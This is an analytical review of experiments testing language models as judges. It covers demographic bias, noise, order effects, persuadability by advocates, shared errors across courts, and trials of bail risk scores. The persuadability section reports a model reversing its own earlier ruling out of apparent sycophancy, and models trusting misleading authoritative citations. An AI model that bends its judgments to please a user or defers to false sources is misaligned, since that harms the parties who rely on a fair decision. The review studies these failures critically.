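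People gave some weight to both law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide justly. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

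With a system like this, whoever writes the instructions decides how much justice counts in every case. The results are more consistent, and Katz and Zamir found much less noise among the models than among people. But the system would also lose the exceptions that a good judge makes. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which summarises Katz's research, describes a similar difference in contract disputes. People sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. Because these cases have no agreed answer, the difference does not yet show that either people or machines are wrong.

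### Experiments that found bias

Other researchers have found that irrelevant facts do change what language models decide. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal cases and chose 65 features that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The features had 161 possible values in total, so writing a version of each case for each value gave 177,100 sets of facts. The researchers left out cases where a feature was legally relevant, such as occupation in bribery cases, and tested 16 models.

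Changing one of these features changed the prison sentence in roughly one case in six. Some of these changes were noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. To find bias, Hu and colleagues looked for changes in the sentence that consistently went in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, so with the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about five apparent biases. Of the 15 models they tested at the least random setting, 14 had more apparent biases than chance could plausibly explain.

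Many of the biases matched those that earlier studies had found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. The defendant's wealth affected 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age affected only one.

The level of the court had one of the most widespread effects. Hu and colleagues had suspected that models might learn to link higher courts with harsher sentences, because those courts hear more serious cases. That inference would be sensible without other information about the crime, but the models already had the facts, so the court's level should have made no difference.

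The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also tended to be more biased. This can happen when matching past sentences means repeating the judges' prejudices. Models with more random output showed fewer biases, probably because noise hides small, consistent differences.

Equal accuracy across groups would not have shown that a model was fair either. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence is 150 for both. It is off by 50 months for each sex, so it is equally accurate for both, but it gives women sentences twice as long.

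These results are a warning, but they don't measure how badly a good AI judge would behave. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court should have used them. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step. The number of biases found is also a poor guide to their size, since 1,100 matched cases can reveal very small effects. Still, Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased.

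*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used a mock sexual assault trial that other researchers had already given to human jurors. The study varied the defendant's race, whether he was a dentist or a landscaper, whether he had one accuser or five, and whether the accusation came 5, 20 or 35 years later. GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,304 verdicts in total. The models convicted in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for the human jurors, even though the models rated the defendant as slightly more likely to be guilty.

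The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones, enough to raise a conviction rate of 17 percent to about 24 percent. The human jurors had also been harder on white defendants. The models' answers to other questions suggest they convicted white defendants more often partly because they treated them as more typical sex offenders. The odds of conviction were also 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper.

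Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds by 18, by far the largest effect. Sun and colleagues also treat this as a bias, which is debatable. Courts often restrict evidence of other allegations, but similar accusations made independently by five people may be good evidence of guilt. Race and occupation are clearer tests of bias than the number of accusers or a long delay, which can also be relevant because memories fade.

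Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not rate white and Black defendants differently. It also responded least to the number of accusers and hardly ever convicted anyone, so its good result on race may partly reflect how little any fact affected it.

Asking a model to compare two defendants directly cannot replace separate trials, because the two methods can give opposite results. o1-preview rated the lower-status defendant as more likely to be guilty when it saw the two versions side by side, but the models convicted the higher-status defendant more often when they saw one version at a time.

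Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. In an employment discrimination case, every model awarded more against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one, by a ratio of about 1.6 to 3. Earlier research on human decisions had found a ratio of 3. Changing an expert witness's university from Yale to Ohio State raised the likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale for the models, compared with 1.5 for human jurors.

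The models rated victims more favorably than people did. They rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, whereas people had raised similar ratings by 0.5. A judge who thinks better of someone just because she was harmed might believe her too readily, although Liu did not test that.

Liu's figures are rough. Each average came from about ten answers and left out refusals, and Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Prestige may also have been partly relevant, since a famous employer may pay more and so owe more in lost earnings.

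The way a defendant speaks can also bias a model. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that the language models they tested were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to recommend harsher punishments for them, although the text never mentioned race. Sun and colleagues cite this as evidence of implicit bias. A developer who tested a model only by changing the defendant's stated race would have missed this bias.

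### How both sets of results can be true

Differences between the models can't fully explain why these studies got different results. GPT-4o showed no clear sympathy effect in the war crimes appeal, yet it rated white defendants as more likely to be guilty in the mock trial. GPT-5 made no errors in the car accident case, while two versions of ChatGPT 5 awarded far more against a prestigious company.

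A likelier explanation is that some questions left more room than others for irrelevant facts to affect the answer. A rule can settle which state's law applies, but no rule determines exactly how many months a thief should serve or how believable a witness is. For those questions, a model has to draw on patterns in the text it learned from, and some of those patterns involve wealth, sex and race. The later runs of the war crimes appeal fit this explanation. Sympathy affected the rulings mainly when the precedent called for overturning the conviction, which went against the models' general tendency to uphold. When the precedent also favored upholding, sympathy had little room to change the outcome.

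Small biases are also hard to detect in yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a model convicts when it puts the chance of guilt above 75 percent, and an irrelevant fact raises its estimate by 3 points. A defendant at 60 percent moves to 63 and is acquitted either way, but one at 74 moves to 77 and is convicted. Researchers who tested only the first case would find no bias in the verdicts. A perfect score in a clear case is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased in close ones, and courts will see many close cases if parties tend to settle the clear ones. Researchers can detect smaller effects by asking the model for a sentence in months or a probability of guilt, as Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did.

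A model may also be neutral about one irrelevant fact and biased about another. Posner and Saran tested only sympathy in their two experiments, though they changed several personal details to create it. Hu and colleagues tested 65 features and found that some affected many models and others hardly any.

A study can show that a model is biased without showing that it is more biased than a judge. Hu and colleagues did not ask human judges to sentence the altered cases, and Liu took the human figures from studies that used different cases. When people and models decided the same cases, the results varied with the fact that was changed. The federal judges responded more to sympathy than GPT-4o did in the war crimes appeal, but neither judges nor GPT-5 clearly responded to it in the car accident case. In a pilot for the mock trial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less biased against white defendants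 than the human jurors were. In the main study, the models were harder on the dentist, but his occupation had made no reliable difference to the jurors.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in these experiments, and OpenAI and Google have released others since. A court considering a current system would need to test it with the instructions the court would use in practice. The test should include close cases of the kind the court hears and change several irrelevant facts one at a time, along with some relevant ones. The court should also give the same versions to some of its own judges to find out whether the system is less biased than they are.

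## Repeating, reordering and re-arguing the same case

A decision can also change when the facts stay the same. Researchers measure this by giving one file to many judges, giving it to one decision-maker repeatedly, rearranging its contents, or having advocates of different skill argue it. Supporters of machine judging claim consistency more confidently than any other advantage. Experiments on sentencing largely support that claim, but tests with hard appeals support it much less.

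### How far judges disagree about one file

In a noise audit, many people decide the same case without consulting each other. The best-known audit of judges, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), analysed the sentences that 208 American federal judges gave to the same 16 invented offenders, all bank robbers or fraudsters, each described by seven facts. The average prison term was seven years. On average, two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years over the same crime, according to Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* All the judges agreed on prison in only three of the 16 cases, UChicago News reports, and in one case the average term was 8.5 years but the harshest was life.

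The judges may have answered carelessly, since nobody was really going to prison. Clancy and colleagues also accepted that a fuller file might have reduced the disagreement. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoids both problems by using a Polish judicial exam. Candidates spend six and a half hours sentencing the same offender from a court file of over 100 pages, and their careers depend on the result. Of 232 candidates, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. The prison terms ran from a few months to several years. Carelessness cannot explain this spread, though experienced colleagues in one courthouse may agree more than candidates at the start of their careers.

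In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide such disagreement into three parts, which Econlib illustrates with baseball umpires. Some umpires call more strikes than others, which is level noise. One may be strict about fastballs and another about curveballs, which is pattern noise. An umpire may also call the same pitch differently on two occasions, which is occasion noise.

Suppose two judges each sentence a robber and a fraudster.

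| | Robbery (months) | Fraud (months) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Judge B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Judge B is more severe on average. Each judge's average is 5 months from the joint average of 45, so level noise contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. If the judges differed only in severity, A would give 50 months for robbery and 30 for fraud, and B would give 60 and 40. Every actual sentence is 10 months away from those figures, so pattern noise contributes another 10² = 100. As a result, the robber gets a shorter sentence from B than from A. If each judge would also give 5 months more or less on a different day, occasion noise would add 25.

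In the American audit, differences between the cases explained 45 percent of the variance in prison terms. The judges' general severity explained 21 percent, and differences in how they weighed particular facts explained about 23 percent. The largest of these differences was over how serious robbery is compared with fraud. Telling harsh judges to be more lenient would therefore leave much of the noise in place. Clancy and colleagues didn't measure occasion noise, so the total noise was probably higher.

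### Close to the average judge

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. All of them sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own were. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the judges' average as a minimal standard. They infer that a model whose sentences are closer to this average than the judges' are is also closer to any plausible right answer, and conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

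That does not follow. Suppose the right sentence is 40 months, two judges give 50 and 70, and a model gives 66.

| | Sentences (months) | Distance from the judges' average of 60 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 50, 70 | 10 | (10² + 30²) / 2 = 500 |
| Model | 66 | 6 | 26² = 676 |

The model is closer to the judges' average than either judge is, but less accurate than the two judges taken together. The judges share a systematic error of 20 months, which a comparison with their average cannot detect, and the model's is slightly larger. If the model had given 54 months, it would have been just as close to the average but much more accurate than the judges, with a squared error of 196.

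With the sentences in the table, the model beats the judges only if the right answer is above about 55 months. The inference therefore holds unless the judges are, on average, more than about five months too harsh. To draw it, Perry and colleagues would need an independent reason to think the judges' shared error is small.

The result still has some value to a defendant. In the example, a court that always imposed the judges' average sentence would have a squared error of 400, compared with 500 if it picked one of the two judges at random. A model that stays close to the average achieves much of that gain and costs far less than a panel of 123 judges. But the gain comes from reducing noise, and having one human judge sentence everybody would also end disagreement between judges.

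### Asking the same model again

A court that used one model for every case would have no level or pattern noise, because nobody else would be deciding. It could still have occasion noise if the model's answers changed from one run to the next.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a model summarise each case in five paragraphs, with names changed and the best arguments for both sides. They then put each question 20 times to three leading models of 2024, using the least random settings available. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before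 answering, did so on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

These figures include questions on which a model gave one stray answer in 20. The cases had also divided the judges who originally heard them. Two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one will disagree two times out of three. A model that favours one party in 14 runs out of 20 gives conflicting answers in 44 percent of pairs of runs. So even this model may be more consistent than a court that assigns cases by lot. To find out whether it is more consistent than a single judge, researchers would need judges to decide the same appeal twice, long enough apart to have forgotten it.

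A legal expert who read some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same considerations differently. This is reassuring about the quality of the reasoning, but the losing party cannot tell from a well-argued opinion whether the next run would have gone the other way. When a human judge settled a child custody question by tossing a coin, Virginia's Supreme Court later removed him from the bench.

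Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Claude 3.5 was the most stable of the three main models, but it agreed with the court's actual decision only 53 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4o and 46 percent for Gemini 1.5. High agreement was unlikely because these appeals had divided expert judges. Still, a court that chose Claude for its consistency would have gained almost nothing in agreement with real rulings.

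A court can easily remedy this kind of noise by running the model 20 times and telling the human judge how many times each side won. A result of 11 to 9 shows that the case is close for the model, which the judge could not tell from a single confident opinion.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Repeated runs do not help if something in the case file biases every run in the same direction. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) examined how the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The models always gave a rating at the end, and in some trials they also gave a provisional one halfway through. An earlier study had put the same cases to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence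 lawyers and laypeople.

| | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both people and models gave more weight to whatever they read last. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as the human participants. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive, so it was less biased than people by this irrelevant factor, though order still affected it somewhat.

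Giving a provisional rating made people weigh the later evidence more heavily, but it raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever part came first, by 0.7 points in one order and nearly 1.3 in the other. A court that asked this model for a preliminary view before the defence had answered would make it more likely to find guilt, without adding any evidence.

Better instructions did little to reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its answer, made no reliable difference. Making the models' output less random left the pattern almost unchanged, which confirms that the pattern is not occasion noise.

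The order effect may be noise or systematic error, depending on how the court arranges its files. If the order varies from case to case, similar defendants get different results. If the prosecution's evidence always comes first, the effect favours every defendant, and comparing defendants will not reveal it. Either way, a court can run a model in both orders and average the results. A human judge can read a file for the first time only once, so this is a practical advantage of machines, provided somebody knows to use it.

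### Changing the advocates

Lawyers' arguments are supposed to influence a judge, so sensitivity to them is harder to assess than sensitivity to the order of documents in a file. A party's right to be heard would mean little if nothing it said could change the result. Advocates also find precedents and objections that a judge might miss. But if a judge always sides with the more skilful advocate, the result depends on which party hired the better lawyer rather than on the merits of the case.

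*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how far advocates' arguments sway models acting as judges. The study used 15 appeals that had divided the original judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, including three of the four advocate models. Several models appeared twice, once with more time to reason and once with less. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then chose a winner.

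Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge that ignored advocacy should have favoured each of them about half the time. For any pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as:

persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

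Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the set-up. The table gives results for five of the set-ups. Its first column covers the most unequal pair of advocates, and its last shows how often a judge abandoned the answer it had reached from the facts alone after reading an unanswered argument for the other side.

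| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Result changes when the order of the parties is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so its last two figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

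The choice of advocate mattered a great deal even when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge. A party with the stronger advocate won 67 percent of the time on average, and would have won only 33 percent of the time if the two sides had swapped advocates. With DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the same swap would have cut that party's chances from 90 to 10 percent. Suttle (2026) warns in *Judge Dread?* that this gives a structural advantage to whoever can pay for the best advocate, human or artificial.

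GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability in the table and is probably the worst judge. It changed its answer in 82 percent of trials when it read only one side, and reversing the order of the parties changed more than half its results. It seems to have been unable to tell which of two arguments was better. A judge that tossed a coin would score zero for persuadability, so a low score is a good sign only if other tests show that the model keeps to its own answers. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do better because they seldom gave up their answers after a one-sided argument.

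However, Claude Sonnet was more likely to change its answer when the conversation included its own earlier decision. It did so in 55 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when it read only the facts and the opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. If a court showed the losing party a draft ruling and invited a reply, that party could gain an advantage by having the last word.

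Reversing the order of the arguments changed between 11 and 58 percent of results across the 20 set-ups. Only eight set-ups consistently favoured the first or the second speaker, so a test for that preference alone would have missed much of the problem. Some of these changes may be due to ordinary instability rather than the order. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, so two runs would differ in 8 to 15 percent of cases. A reversal rate of 11 percent is within that range. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, so two runs would differ in at most 6 percent of cases, and its reversal rate of 18 percent needs another explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to repeat each trial with the same arguments in the same order.

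### Good reasons and good writing

Persuadability is a fault only when judges respond to the wrong things. A stronger advocate who wins by finding a relevant precedent may improve the result, but if the same points win because of smoother prose, the result is no better and the other party has reason to complain.

Suttle and Lillis found signs that legal content mattered. They had each of two advocates argue against another version of itself, with only one version given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. The judges were also generally harder to persuade on Irish cases than on American ones, although models probably know less Irish law. If the judges responded only to style, we might expect them to be easier to persuade when they knew less of the law. This comparison is weak evidence,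 though, because it covers only five cases from each country.

A comparison with human ratings is less comforting. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates and the models rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. But the models consistently rated GPT-4o the worst and neither graduate did, so the models were responding to something the graduates did not think important. The graduates are not a very reliable standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

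An advocate can also persuade a model with bad law. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that legal language models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. The models, especially the larger ones, tended to trust false information from an authoritative source even when it conflicted with what they had learned. Ordinary deference to precedent, which Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o, becomes a weakness if a party can supply a precedent that is outdated or doesn't apply.

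None of these experiments shows that models are more persuadable than human judges. Clients pay high fees for good lawyers partly because they believe that advocacy works on people too. For a fair comparison, experienced judges would have to decide the same appeals with the same pairs of arguments, assigned at random. A judge could not decide the same case afresh after the advocates switched sides, so researchers would need many judges, each deciding several different cases. A hundred decisions would measure the stronger advocate's win rate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a human rate of 65 percent from DeepSeek-chat's 90 but not from GPT-5.1's 72.

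The comparison would also need realistic conditions. Human judges question advocates and have clerks to check the citations, which should protect a party whose lawyer has missed something. They also watch the advocates perform, which may make them easier to sway than a model reading 300 words. Until somebody runs such an experiment, there is no evidence that good lawyers sway AI judges either less or more than human ones.

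### One model in every court

When many institutions rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the algorithm's mistakes could affect all of them at once.

Suppose 1,000 cases depend on one point of law, which each human judge has a 20 percent chance of getting wrong. If the cases go to 1,000 different judges whose errors are independent, about 200 will be decided wrongly. If one model decides all the cases and also has a 20 percent chance of misunderstanding the point, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

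Appeals also correct fewer errors when every judge is a copy of the same model. If three independent judges rehear a case and each has a 20 percent chance of error, the majority will be wrong only 10.4 percent of the time. If the judges are instead three copies of one model that share its misunderstanding, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as one copy. When human judges disagree, a higher court can also see from their conflicting rulings that the law needs settling, but a model that makes the same mistake everywhere produces no such conflict.

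Switching to a different model for the appeal may not help much. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the court on little more than half of the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected. If their errors had been independent, the two models would have agreed with each other about 50 percent of the time, but they agreed 79 percent of the time. The summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, in which case the models were responding sensibly to what they read. Similar training may also have given them similar leanings. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) also found significant consistency between different models in sentencing. The study presents this as a sign of reliability, which it is if the shared answer is right, but it also makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence than a second independent judge's would be.

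Human judges' errors are not independent either, because judges learn from the same textbooks and a supreme court's mistaken ruling binds every court below it. Legal systems accept this risk of shared errors for the sake of consistency. But a supreme court publishes its ruling and its reasons, so lawyers know which proposition to challenge. A model's misunderstanding may never be written down as a rule that anyone can read.

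But a consistent error is easier to correct than 200 separate ones, once somebody finds it. Developers can change the system, rerun the old files and identify everyone whose result would have been different. This advantage depends on keeping the old model. Suttle and Lillis lost access to Gemini 3 Pro in the middle of their research, and a court that rented its AI judge from a company might discover an error after the model responsible no longer existed. Courts could avoid this by running a model whose files they hold.

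The exchange works well for questions that experienced lawyers can check, such as whether a builder gave notice in time. It works much less well for sentencing, where a shared error is hard to expose and the variety of human judges at least prevents one person's view of punishment from governing every case. A court that wants an independent second opinion on a model's decision must ask someone who has not seen that decision.

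## Measuring what happens when a human judge uses the machine

Most of the systems that courts use only advise the judge, who makes the decision, so testing the system by itself is not enough. Researchers have studied judges' final decisions in several American courts. The judges usually moved some way toward the machine's advice, but it is much harder to show that their decisions got better.

### Three ways to decide

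A full test compares three arrangements: the judge alone, the machine alone, and the judge with the machine. Suppose 100 defendants come to court. The judge alone would get 30 cases wrong and the machine alone would get 25 wrong, with 10 cases that both get wrong. They disagree on 35 cases, and the machine is right in 20 and the judge in 15. The result of combining them depends on which of these disagreements lead the judge to defer to the machine.

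| What the judge does when they disagree | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Never follows the machine | 30 |
| Always follows it | 25 |
| Follows it in a random half of the cases | 27.5 on average |
| Follows it only when it is right | 10 |
| Follows it only when it is wrong | 45 |

A machine that is more accurate than the judge can still make her decisions worse if she follows its advice in the wrong cases. To measure its effect, we need to know in which cases she follows the advice, not just how often.

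### Two randomised trials

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) made all three comparisons in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature.

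Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved without it, but researchers can still measure whether the score reduces needless bail orders if they randomly assign which cases the judge decides with it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, needless bail orders fall from 150 to 130. That fall equals the rise of 20 in people who were released and stayed out of trouble, which researchers can count. They don't need to know the figure of 750, only that random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

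Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. This held for needless bail, for releases followed by a new arrest, and for the two combined, and it held among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a first analysis of the trial, had found only suggestive evidence that seeing the score led the judge to avoid harsh decisions for some women and to be stricter with risky men.

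The trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, since each group had only about 945 cases. The judge may also have learned from seeing the score in some cases and applied that learning to cases where the score was hidden, which would make the score look less influential than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how researchers' method of assigning cases can change the effect they measure.

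No court let the PSA decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. They still showed that following every PSA recommendation would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed, particularly for non-white defendants. For anyone who considers a needless bail order at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest, the judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

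However, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the unaided judge imposed it in 25 percent. A stricter decision-maker will usually impose more needless bail even if its predictions are better. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the county's rule for turning scores into recommendations than against the scores. The same applies to Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the facts used by the PSA. It also imposed more needless bail than the judge.

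*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The table compares it with the Dane County trial, using counts from the 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper.

| Share of cases (%) | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 70 | 76 | 42 | 48 |
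| Judge was stricter | 9 | 7 | 53 | 46 |
| Judge was more lenient | 21 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25 | 26 | 82 | 76 |

Judges in both Dane County and Utah agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it. In Dane County, this made them stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. In Utah, where most disagreements came from judges being stricter than the recommendation, cash bail became less common. Whether a risk score makes a court stricter or more lenient therefore depends partly on how strict the court already was.

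Whether the Utah decisions also improved depends on how one weighs the possible harms. The more harm Imai and colleagues assigned to cash bail itself, the more the comparison favoured judges who saw the score. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if a defendant goes free. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent risk of a new arrest if released, and cash bail would cut the risk to 10 percent for one and leave it at 40 for the other. Both would get the same score, although bail would lower the risk for only one of them. To estimate the effects of bail, the researchers had to assume that they had seen everything that influenced the judges. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges decided from files without a hearing.

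Other research also suggests modest effects. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites a review of 22 observational studies. The review found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), field studies often find smaller effects than tests of the algorithm alone would predict.

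### Which overrides help

An override is a judge's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation. Defenders of overrides have in mind cases like the broken leg, where the judge knows something important that the formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how often overrides help, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where every judge saw a risk score.

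A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To test only her predictions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge had kept the algorithm's ranking and only moved the cutoff, the defendants she released would have had the same rate of misconduct as those released by the algorithm.

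Suppose a judge releases 70 percent of defendants, and 19 percent of those commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of them, so the researchers estimated what the group's misconduct rate would have been if all of them had been released. They did this by extending the trend across stricter and more lenient judges, much as Arnold and colleagues had in New York. If the estimate is 17 percent, the judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2 percentage points.

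In the real data, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges were hard to recognise in advance. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar political affiliations. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on file. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

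The successful judges seem to have differed from the others by using information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group of judges that predicted their releases from the facts available to the algorithm. The less successful judges did worse than their model, as experts usually do, while the successful judges did better than theirs. The successful judges were therefore drawing on real knowledge when they departed from their usual policy.

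The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and not enough to warning signs noted by pretrial officers. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the successful judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important.

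These differences are only suggestive, because *Man and machine* reports 62 judges, so the successful tenth was about six people. The study also had no group of judges working without the score, so we can't tell whether the score helped the other judges. They may have done worse than the algorithm but better than they would have done without the score.

Angelova and colleagues could treat extra misconduct as a mistake because the law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, so concern about a different kind of misconduct is unlikely to explain the judges' overrides. Sentencing judges have more freedom, which makes their overrides harder to interpret.

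### Mercy for the young in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges responded to the score. Offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

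Incarceration did not fall overall, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. If the score had helped judges choose whom to lock up, this shift should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges were often lenient with young offenders despite their high scores. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so a score designed only to predict reoffending will lead to harsher recommendations for the young. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the gap between offenders under 23 and older ones grew, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations.

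| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | As judges used the score | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old may know that the 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend. It would be a mistake to count her decision as a prediction error, because she was sentencing according to blame. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors for this reason, even in bail cases. That criticism is weaker where the law lets judges consider only risk, because a bail judge who is lenient toward young defendants for being less blameworthy is then using a factor the law excludes.

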